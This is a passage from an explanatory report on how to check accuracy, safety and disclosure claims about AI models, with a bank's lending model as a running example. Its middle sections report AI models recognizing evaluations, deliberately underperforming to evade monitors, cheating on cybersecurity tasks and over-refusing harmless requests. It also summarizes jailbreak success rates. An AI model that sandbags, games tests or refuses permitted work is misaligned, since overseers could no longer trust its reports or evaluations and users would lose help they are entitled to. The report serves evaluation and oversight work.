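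Even a correct AUC is a poor guide to how many alerts are false. When the researchers set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The AUC also depends on what the tester counts. At Michigan, the same model tested on the same patients had an AUC of 0.82 when each patient encounter counted once and 0.72 when every 15-minute score during a stay counted separately.

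### Other populations and later years

An accuracy figure that is correct for one group of people may be wrong for another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse at hospitals with sicker patients. A lender faces the same problem if it develops a model on customers who visit its branches, then uses it on people who apply online.

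Accuracy can also change over time, which is known as drift. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by STAT in which the predictive value of Epic's algorithm fell significantly over the years. A credit model might drift because of a recession, a new loan product or a change in who applies.

Using a model can change the data that testers later use to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert might prompt those orders, which would help make the alert look correct. The researchers think the effect was small, because the recorded sepsis rate did not rise after the hospitals introduced the new version.

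### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is a further problem for language models. Developers train them on vast amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers from tests later used to evaluate them. A high score may then reflect memorization rather than skill.

One way to detect this is to compare the model's scores on questions published before and after the end of its training data. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes sharp drops in the scores of DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT-4o on LeetCode programming problems published after their training data ended. Newer problems may be harder, so the tester should also check whether scores drop as much for models with more recent training data. If there are few newer problems, the score on them will be imprecise.

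Developers often search their training data for copies of test questions and remove them, but the search can miss paraphrases. An outsider has little way to confirm that a test was absent from the training data. Results on questions written after training are therefore better evidence of performance than the developer's assurance.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

A score can also come from a different version of the model than the one released. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The announcement accurately attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

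LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the experimental version's answers as long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

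The released model was not necessarily poor, since it ranked 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time (Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*). Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

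Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the same leaderboard in the month before the release. LMArena let a few companies do this and publish only the results they chose. The practice inflates scores even if no variant is better than the others. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every result permanently. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had entered its own models, as the paper discloses.

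### Repeating a developer's test

Two honest testers can get very different scores from the same model. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, collects such cases:

| Model | Test | Gap between two reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.9 points |
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 15.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | About 18.5 points |
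| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU-Pro | About 22 points |

The two LLaMA 65B scores came from identical weights. Meta let Llama 3.1 70B reason in writing before it answered, and got a different score than a public leaderboard that used its own procedure. These gaps are larger than many of the differences that companies advertise between competing models.

Changing only the random seed can move a model's score on a mathematics test by 5 to 15 percentage points, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Some of these tests are so short that one question is worth two or three percentage points. The same review describes a study of 20 models in which rewording the prompts without changing their meaning often reversed the rankings.

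Users run into these problems too. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examined discussions on Hugging Face, 12 of which were about test scores. About half of those involved trouble reproducing a published figure, sometimes even with the officially recommended settings. The sample is small, and people whose results matched had little reason to post.

Developers do not always test the competing models they compare with their own. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on downloadable language models. Developers reran the competing models under the same conditions in only eight of the reports, and copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports in 22. Eight reports included a test by a third party. Copying can be unavoidable, for instance when a competitor's model is not available to run, but readers need to know which scores the developer copied.

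To let an outsider repeat a test, a report needs to state:

- the exact version of the model and the date its training data end
- the version of the test, the questions used and when they were written
- the full prompts, including any worked examples
- the settings, the random seeds and the number of attempts at each question
- any tools the model could use and how much text it could generate while reasoning
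- how the tester scored the answers, and how refusals and crashes counted
- the number of cases and the margin of error

Scoring needs particular care when another language model grades the answers, because such graders may prefer longer answers or whichever answer they see first. According to *Large Language Models*, these graders' agreement with human graders falls toward 70% when the two models being compared are close in quality.

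A developer may have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since published questions can end up in a model's training data. It can then let an outside tester hold the questions and run the test, so that readers have to trust the tester rather than the company whose model is being graded.

### What loan repayments reveal

A bank can check the accuracy of a lending model more easily than most chatbot developers can check theirs, because borrowers eventually repay or default. The bank would record these outcomes even if it had no model to check, and the model has no influence over how the accounts department counts a missed payment. Outcomes analysis, one of the three parts of bank validation, relies on these records.

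A chat rarely produces such an outcome. If the model tells a customer that a loan has no early repayment fee when it does, the customer may never find out, or may discover the fee three years later and not connect it with the chat. The bank can have staff grade a sample of conversations, but each graded answer costs money and the grades depend on the staff's judgment.

However, loan records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the bank refuses the 3,000 with the worst scores. The model predicts that 600 (20%) of those refused would have defaulted. If only 300 would have defaulted, the model has greatly overestimated their risk, but the bank can't detect the error from its repayment records. It also couldn't detect the error if 1,200 would have defaulted.

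The gap also affects the AUC. Borrowers who passed the bank's screening resemble one another more than applicants do, which usually makes them harder to rank, so the AUC measured on them may be lower than the AUC for all applicants. It could be higher if the model ranks unusual applicants poorly. Retraining on the same records does not help, because each new version learns mainly from people whom earlier models or loan officers approved.

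Banks have several ways to reduce the problem, none of them perfect:

- They can buy credit bureau data on how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although some got no loan anywhere and others got one on different terms.
- They can estimate the missing outcomes statistically, a practice called reject inference, but this requires assumptions that the repayment records cannot test.
- They can lend to a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse.

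Random lending gives the clearest evidence. If the bank lent to a random 200 of the 3,000 and the model's 20% estimate was right, about 40 would default, and the probability of seeing only 20 defaults would be below 1 in 1,000. The bank would have to accept some losses, though, and it should not lend to people who clearly cannot afford the payments.

### Testing the bank's third sentence

If the bank's validators recompute the AUC and get 0.81, the sentence is true of the loans in the test. But a reader still cannot tell from it whether the loans were recent, whether the model was trained on them, or what the bank counts as a default. Only some definitions count a borrower who is 30 days late as a defaulter, and the AUC may change with the definition, as it did for sepsis.

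The number of defaulters, which largely determines the margin of error, is also missing. With only 100 defaulters, the margin would be about ±0.05, so a competitor's AUC of 0.84 would not be clear evidence of a better model.

A checkable version might read: "We tested version 4 of the scoring model on all 60,000 loans we made from January to June 2025, none of which we used in training. Within 12 months, 1,800 borrowers fell at least 90 days behind. The AUC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.82). The test does not cover applicants we refused." The bank should also report separate results for the main groups of borrowers. Because the AUC does not measure calibration, the bank should compare predicted and actual default rates as well.

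## Claims about risks, safeguards and procedures

Safety claims can rarely be settled as clearly as the accuracy of the bank's scoring model, which loan repayments eventually reveal. Documents often conflate three such claims: that a safeguard works, that a risk is low, and that the organization followed a procedure. The bank's statement "The chat refuses 95% of harmful requests" is a claim that a safeguard works. "A person reviews every refusal of credit" describes a procedure. "The bank has taken appropriate measures to reduce risk" combines a claim about procedure with a hint that little risk remains.

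A company that describes its risks, safeguards and procedures can be right about one and wrong about another. A chatbot that refuses 95% of requests for help with forged payslips may still be dangerous if it produces excellent forgeries for the other 5%, while one that refuses nothing may be fairly harmless if the model is too weak to help a forger. A bank may test its chatbot every month, as its policy requires, and get terrible results each time.

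### What a 95% refusal rate shows

Claims about safeguards are the easiest to check, because a tester can attack the safeguards and count the failures. Suppose the bank sent its chat assistant 400 harmful requests and it refused 380. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 92% to 97%, but this accounts only for sampling error, not for the choice of requests. Most commercial models refuse a blunt request for a forged payslip, so a test full of blunt requests gives a high score. Requests disguised as fiction, or split across several innocent-looking messages, are harder to catch.

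The rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. An inconsistent chat might refuse each request 95% of the time, while a consistent one might always refuse 380 of the 400 and always answer the other 20, and both would score 95%. Users of the inconsistent chat can improve their odds by rewording a request. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of success, they have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 tries and a 90% chance within 45. With the consistent chat, rewording doesn't help with the 380 requests it refuses, and it answers the other 20 on the first try.

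A high refusal rate can also come from a chatbot that refuses too much. BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts, therefore has two scores, one for refusing hazardous requests and one for answering harmless or borderline ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on October 29, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of them and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. A self-description that gave only the refusal rate for hazardous prompts would have left out both the excessive refusals and the later improvement.

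Wrong refusals matter more in ordinary use than in a test, because most customers ask for nothing harmful. If 20 of the bank's 10,000 daily messages are harmful, a 95% refusal rate stops 19 of them. If the chat also refuses 1% of the harmless messages, it wrongly refuses about 100, and about five out of six refusals are mistakes. The Chinese standard limits such mistakes by testing the model on questions it should answer.

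Refusal rates can rise or fall after release. SecureBio found that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. The refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier risen from 46% to 74%. Almost all of the later Gemini refusals came from a filter outside the model, so Google had probably changed the filter rather than the model.

To test the fifth sentence, the bank's validators could write 400 harmful requests that a lender might receive, such as how to obtain another customer's balance, and put each one in five wordings. They could add 400 harmless requests that sound similar, such as how to report a forged payslip. The bank could then write: "In October 2026 the chat refused 380 of 400 harmful requests in their original wording, and refused 308 of the 400 in all five wordings. It wrongly refused 12 of 400 harmless requests." If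 each wording had an independent 5% chance of failure, about 77% of the harmful requests would be refused every time, so a result of 308 would be expected. The bank should also let an outside tester see the requests.

### System cards and outside tests

Companies choose the tests in their own system cards, which makes it difficult to compare one company's model with another's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, runs the same tests on models from many developers. For chemical and biological weapons, it measures how often a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a safeguard) succeeds in a single attempt. It also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. These are its results for three models released in November:

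| Model | Chemical jailbreaks that succeed | Biological jailbreaks that succeed | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% chance of success per attempt would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. In practice, skill seems to matter more than persistence. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had had that same chance, almost anyone who sent 200 would have succeeded at least once. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 each, yet only 1,179 of them, or 26%, ever succeeded. Some may have given up after a few messages, but the average rate probably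 understates what the best attackers can do.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break each model's safeguards reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Readers can compare that sum with what a criminal might be willing to pay, which is hard to do with a percentage.

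The result also depends on which safeguards are switched on. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, about three weeks before its release. In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get around the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the external biology filters refused 2.1% of these requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100%.

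With the full production safeguards, the model refused 100% of these requests throughout. OpenAI could therefore have truthfully published a 100% refusal rate without mentioning that the filters accounted for almost all the refusals. SecureBio wanted the model itself to refuse as well, because attackers may get past the filters and some trusted customers may use the model without them.

Its perfect score doesn't contradict Gray Swan's 2.9%, since Gray Swan used jailbreaks. Neither result shows that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) was misleading. The card disclosed that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks during development and that the company had adjusted what they refuse. The outside tests mainly add a comparison with competitors and a second estimate of the problem's size. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, so readers have to trust it too.

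### Models that recognize a test

All these tests rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI also reported in its card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects future versions to always recognize evaluations. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length.

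A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, which makes very good results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a test inspired by one of the agent incidents of 2026. An earlier model, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. OpenAI may have fixed the behavior, or the new model may have recognized the test, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

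More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on predicting bad behavior by simulating the company's internal coding work. A simpler option for the bank is to have its validators send test requests through the public website, where they look much like other customers' messages.

### How hard did anyone look?

A claim that a risk is low usually rests on a search that found little. The result depends on the searchers' skill, time and access, and on how many questions they asked.

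The measured rate of cheating can depend heavily on how closely the records are read, as studies of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, show. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that a US government agency had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined, and that another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks and had each of the 1,518 records audited individually. When the models were given no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of their successes involved it, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The studies used different models and counted different things, so closer reading does not explain the whole gap. Still, a company that relied on the earlier figures could have written in good faith that cheating was rare.

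A test's format can also hide an improvement between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test in which they had to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio used a harder version, in which a model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the newer model knew no more virology than the older one.

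A model may sometimes make its own evaluations unreliable by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without being detected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. This does not show that the model does so unprompted, but it makes a low score on a dangerous skill weaker evidence that the model lacks that skill.

### Making the search visible

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, which ask, among other things, whether a report states:

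- which result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability
- which safeguards were active during the test
- how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, known as elicitation
- how well human experts did on the same questions
- what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the company wrote this down in advance
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed

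A company that tests a model only with its safeguards on may make it look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Comparing the model's score with human scores makes it easier to interpret. On the virology test, for example, SecureBio measured about 61% for an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant, while experts averaged around 22%. Some details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show those details to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

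Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of their time. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the companies could object before the scores became final. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, described the elicitation in full or specified concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions about danger.

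The reports predate the standard, and newer ones may be better. STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a company could score well by fully describing a poor test. Even a good test measures something narrower than risk, because someone who gets excellent answers about a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to cause harm. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a study of how far such scores are from an estimate of real-world danger.

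The bank faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If it says that its chatbot poses a low risk of helping fraudsters, it should also say who tested the chatbot by trying to get its help with fraud, how long they tried and how far they succeeded. Two weeks of attempts by an experienced fraud investigator would be better evidence than a thousand automated questions.

### Did a person really review the refusal?

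The claim that a person reviews every refusal of credit is about what the bank's staff do, so testing the chat doesn't reveal whether it is true. A checker needs records, interviews and, ideally, a visit.

The checker should start from the scoring model's log of refusals rather than the reviewers' own list, which would omit any case they never saw. If reviewers skip 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one skipped case. For each case, the log should record who opened the file, when, and for how long.

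Simple arithmetic can show that a review is only nominal. If the bank refuses 3,000 applicants a month and its only reviewer has 20 hours a month to check the refusals, that leaves 24 seconds per case. Interviews help too, because a reviewer may admit to approving the model's decisions in batches.

The most revealing check is for the auditor, with the bank's permission, to give the reviewers some invented applications that the model has refused for an obviously bad reason, such as an income with a missing zero. If the reviewers correct 18 of 20 refusals, the review works fairly well. If they correct only two, the statement about review may be literally true but still mislead anyone who relies on it.

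An auditor cannot check the claim "The bank has taken appropriate measures to reduce risk" until the bank lists the measures. The bank might write that staff test the chatbot each month, that a named manager can switch it off, and that it investigates every complaint within ten days. An auditor can then look for the monthly results, ask the manager to demonstrate the switch, and compare the dates on a sample of complaints. Whether these measures are enough is still a matter of judgment.

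### Four levels of assurance

The same problem is much larger at an AI company, where a claim about procedures may cover thousands of staff and many unreleased models. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 differ in how long the auditors spend, what they can see and what they can conclude:

| Level | Duration | Access | A possible conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
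|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Anything the company hides, and gaps between its documents and its practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, full safety documents and staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
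| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions | The company has carried out no secret training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

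The sample conclusion at level 1 is a good model for any "no evidence" claim, because it includes the length and method of the search. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra was on a similar scale, with first findings after four days and a final report after 18.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. They want level 1 audits for all leading AI systems and level 2 audits soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, but they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

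Critics of this kind of audit point out that the company usually pays the auditor. An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient, and the company can look for a more agreeable one next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, as the United States has for auditors of listed companies. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

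These are sensible remedies, but the strictest ones belong to levels that nobody can yet deliver. Level 1, the most practical today, has the lightest rules on independence. The bank's in-house validators face a similar conflict, which is why effective challenge requires incentives to find fault. Several contributors to the proposal also work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit from more demand for audits.

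Another objection is that too few people can do the work. A full audit requires experts in AI, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and AI companies compete for many of the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, hire subcontractors and automate routine checks, with an accreditation program to maintain quality. They concede that the profession will struggle to grow quickly without lowering its standards. Until there are enough auditors, companies may have to limit deep audits to the claims that would cause the most harm if false.

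### Liability for false statements

The law can penalize false claims even when nobody can audit them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and any role that outside evaluators played.

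SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. Promises that used to be voluntary are now enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer words.

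New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two laws cover information security fully but misuse and unintended behavior only in part. The laws leave out social harms such as addiction to AI. Neither law would apply to the bank's scoring model, which is far too small, but both could apply to the seller of model X.

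An attorney general can rarely spot a false statement from outside the company, so these laws depend heavily on employees to report them. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who tell the authorities or their superiors about a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

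In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" in cybersecurity capability. The group argued that this rating triggered a requirement for safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions.

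OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute was more about what the framework required than about what OpenAI had done, and clearer wording could have settled it before the release.

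## What the documents leave out

A model's description can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the bank's validators find that the scoring model's AUC is 0.81 for all borrowers but only 0.62 for the self-employed. If the bank published only the first number, a self-employed applicant would reasonably assume the model works as well for them as for anyone else.

The missing result could be absent in any of four ways:

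| What is wrong | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| No document | The bank publishes nothing about the lending assistant |
| Empty field | A template asks for results by group, and the bank leaves the space blank |
| General answer | The bank writes that it "monitors performance across customer groups" |
| Information held in another document | The figure of 0.62 is in a validation report that few readers will find |

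Readers who find an empty field at least know what to ask for. A general answer is often worse, because it looks like an answer but may be impossible to disprove. Several research groups have counted such gaps, and their results depend heavily on where they looked and what they accepted as an answer.

### Transparency scores for AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored the main developers of general-purpose models since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), covers 13 companies, with 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

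The final average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed much more about some subjects than others:

| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25% |
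| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Who uses the model and in which products | 29% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for customers and outside developers | 75% |

Companies were most open about the rules and tools they give their customers. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers could not rule out that the models had been trained on the questions. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

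Some companies gave reasons for not answering. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 questions. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers. IBM answered all 34 questions about data, computing power and other resources, so disclosure is possible, but IBM sells mainly to businesses that want such details. A company competing to build the most capable model may have more to lose by disclosing them. Even so, an open refusal is more useful than no answer, because readers learn that the company is withholding something.

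### Why the average fell in 2025

The fall from 58 to 40.69 probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the test changed. Of its 100 questions, 55 were new, 36 were adapted and only nine stayed the same. Several answers also had to meet a higher standard. A company could once earn a point by listing "text generation" among its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

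The index also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22 points. Only seven companies wrote their own reports, half as many as in 2024. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources, and these scored about half as high as the companies' own. A company writing its own report can reveal facts that outsiders couldn't find, though companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general.

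Wan and colleagues give scores in both years for eight companies, whose average fell from about 53 to 47. This drop is much smaller, but it still comes from comparing answers to different questions. Individual scores moved much more than the average, and in both directions. IBM gained 31 points, while Mistral lost 37 and Meta lost 29. A ninth company, AI21 Labs, also lost some points.

Some companies now disclose less than they used to, regardless of how disclosure is scored. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens but stopped giving a figure. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

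*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* does not appear to have a 2026 edition. Its website (Stanford CRFM, 2025) presents the December 2025 results as the latest, and the journal paper by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) covers the same edition. The researchers expected the EU's training-content summaries to raise later scores, but some of those summaries are still missing.

### Safety results for AI agents

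For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used AI agents. They relied on public sources up to the end of 2025 and had a second researcher review every entry. They wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. The difference matters because a company may have run many safety tests without publishing any.

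Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 contained no information. Results from the developers' own safety tests were published for only five of the 30 agents, and the researchers could document third-party testing for only three. Capability scores were published for nine. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For others, the available safety documents often described only the underlying model. An agent's tools and permissions can create dangers that a test of the model alone would miss.

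A filled entry may also contain little information. HubSpot disclosed that a security firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but not how the firm tried or whether it succeeded, so readers can't tell whether the product is secure.

Staufer and colleagues found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China. They caution that the others may have unpublished frameworks. The safety assessments in Chinese filings, for example, are not public.

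### Following the links in a model card

Early studies of documentation mostly counted what was in the model card. *What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were among the least often completed (cited in *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026). Puhlfürß and colleagues looked at ten cards more closely. All described the data, training or test results, but none explained which factors affect the model's accuracy, even though the original model card has a section for them.

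A blank in the card may have an answer in a linked paper. To measure how often this happens, Xu and colleagues examined 26 models that can write computer code, along with 77 documents. They covered 20 ethical subjects, including privacy, licensing, emissions and the pay of people who prepare training data. For each subject, a language model answered five questions about each document:

1. Does it mention the subject at all?
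2. Does it say more than that the subject exists or that someone considered it?
3. Does it name a specific object, process or party?
4. Could an outsider identify what it names?
5. Does it give something an outsider could verify, such as a link or a figure?

The score is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no". A blank scores 0, and a general answer usually scores 1 or 2. The language model had to quote a passage for every "yes". On a sample of 230 scores, it gave exactly the same score as human readers in an estimated 76% of cases.

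The average score was 1.77 out of 5 when the researchers counted only the model cards. Adding the linked documents raised it to 2.82 and cut the share of subjects with no information from 55% to 34%. Extra documents could never lower a model's score, because the researchers used the best score from any document. But the size of the increase shows that a study of cards alone can greatly underestimate what developers have published.

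For example, none of the 26 cards used Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions, although several of the linked papers gave figures. An automated tool that compiles inventories of AI components listed the energy use of one OLMo 2 model as missing, but the model's paper reported 131 megawatt-hours for its main training.

Including the documents that cards link to can reverse the trend in disclosure. Xu and colleagues compared successive releases by their cards alone and found 14 large declines in disclosure and 7 large improvements. When they included the linked documents, they found 7 large declines and 16 large improvements.

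The links helped much less with labor conditions. Fair wages scored 1.04 and working conditions 0.54 even after the researchers had read everything. The StarCoder paper, a rare exception, reported that data workers earned $7.30 an hour.

Links can also lead readers to the wrong facts. The card for the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 received full marks for emissions, yet the paper it links to gives emissions only for two smaller versions. Two Qwen cards link to pages that now describe newer models. The Code Llama card reports emissions of 65.3 tonnes and the paper reports 228.55 tonnes, because the card covers nine models and the paper covers 12. Such errors barely changed the overall averages, but they could badly mislead someone choosing a particular model. The bank can reduce this risk by naming the exact version and page whenever its description cites another document.

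### Disclosure scores and the truth

All three groups of researchers scored whether a developer had disclosed something, not whether it was true. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and Xu and colleagues point out that judging a developer's actual conduct would require evidence such as internal records. A company that scored 95 could therefore have given less accurate answers than one that scored 14.

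A document can score well with little substance. One dataset card received 5 out of 5 for fair wages because it named the standards a contractor used to set pay, though it didn't state any wage. Companies can also learn what scorers want. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers copied their format. A shared format makes answers easier to compare but not more accurate.

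The scores are still useful for finding missing claims, since a claim has to be made before anyone can check it. But they are a poor basis for deciding which of two products is safer.

### New York City's hiring law

A law requiring companies to publish a document is hard to enforce when each company decides whether the law applies to it. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for race and gender bias every year, and they must publish the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

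For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used the kind of software the law covers and others may have decided that theirs was exempt.

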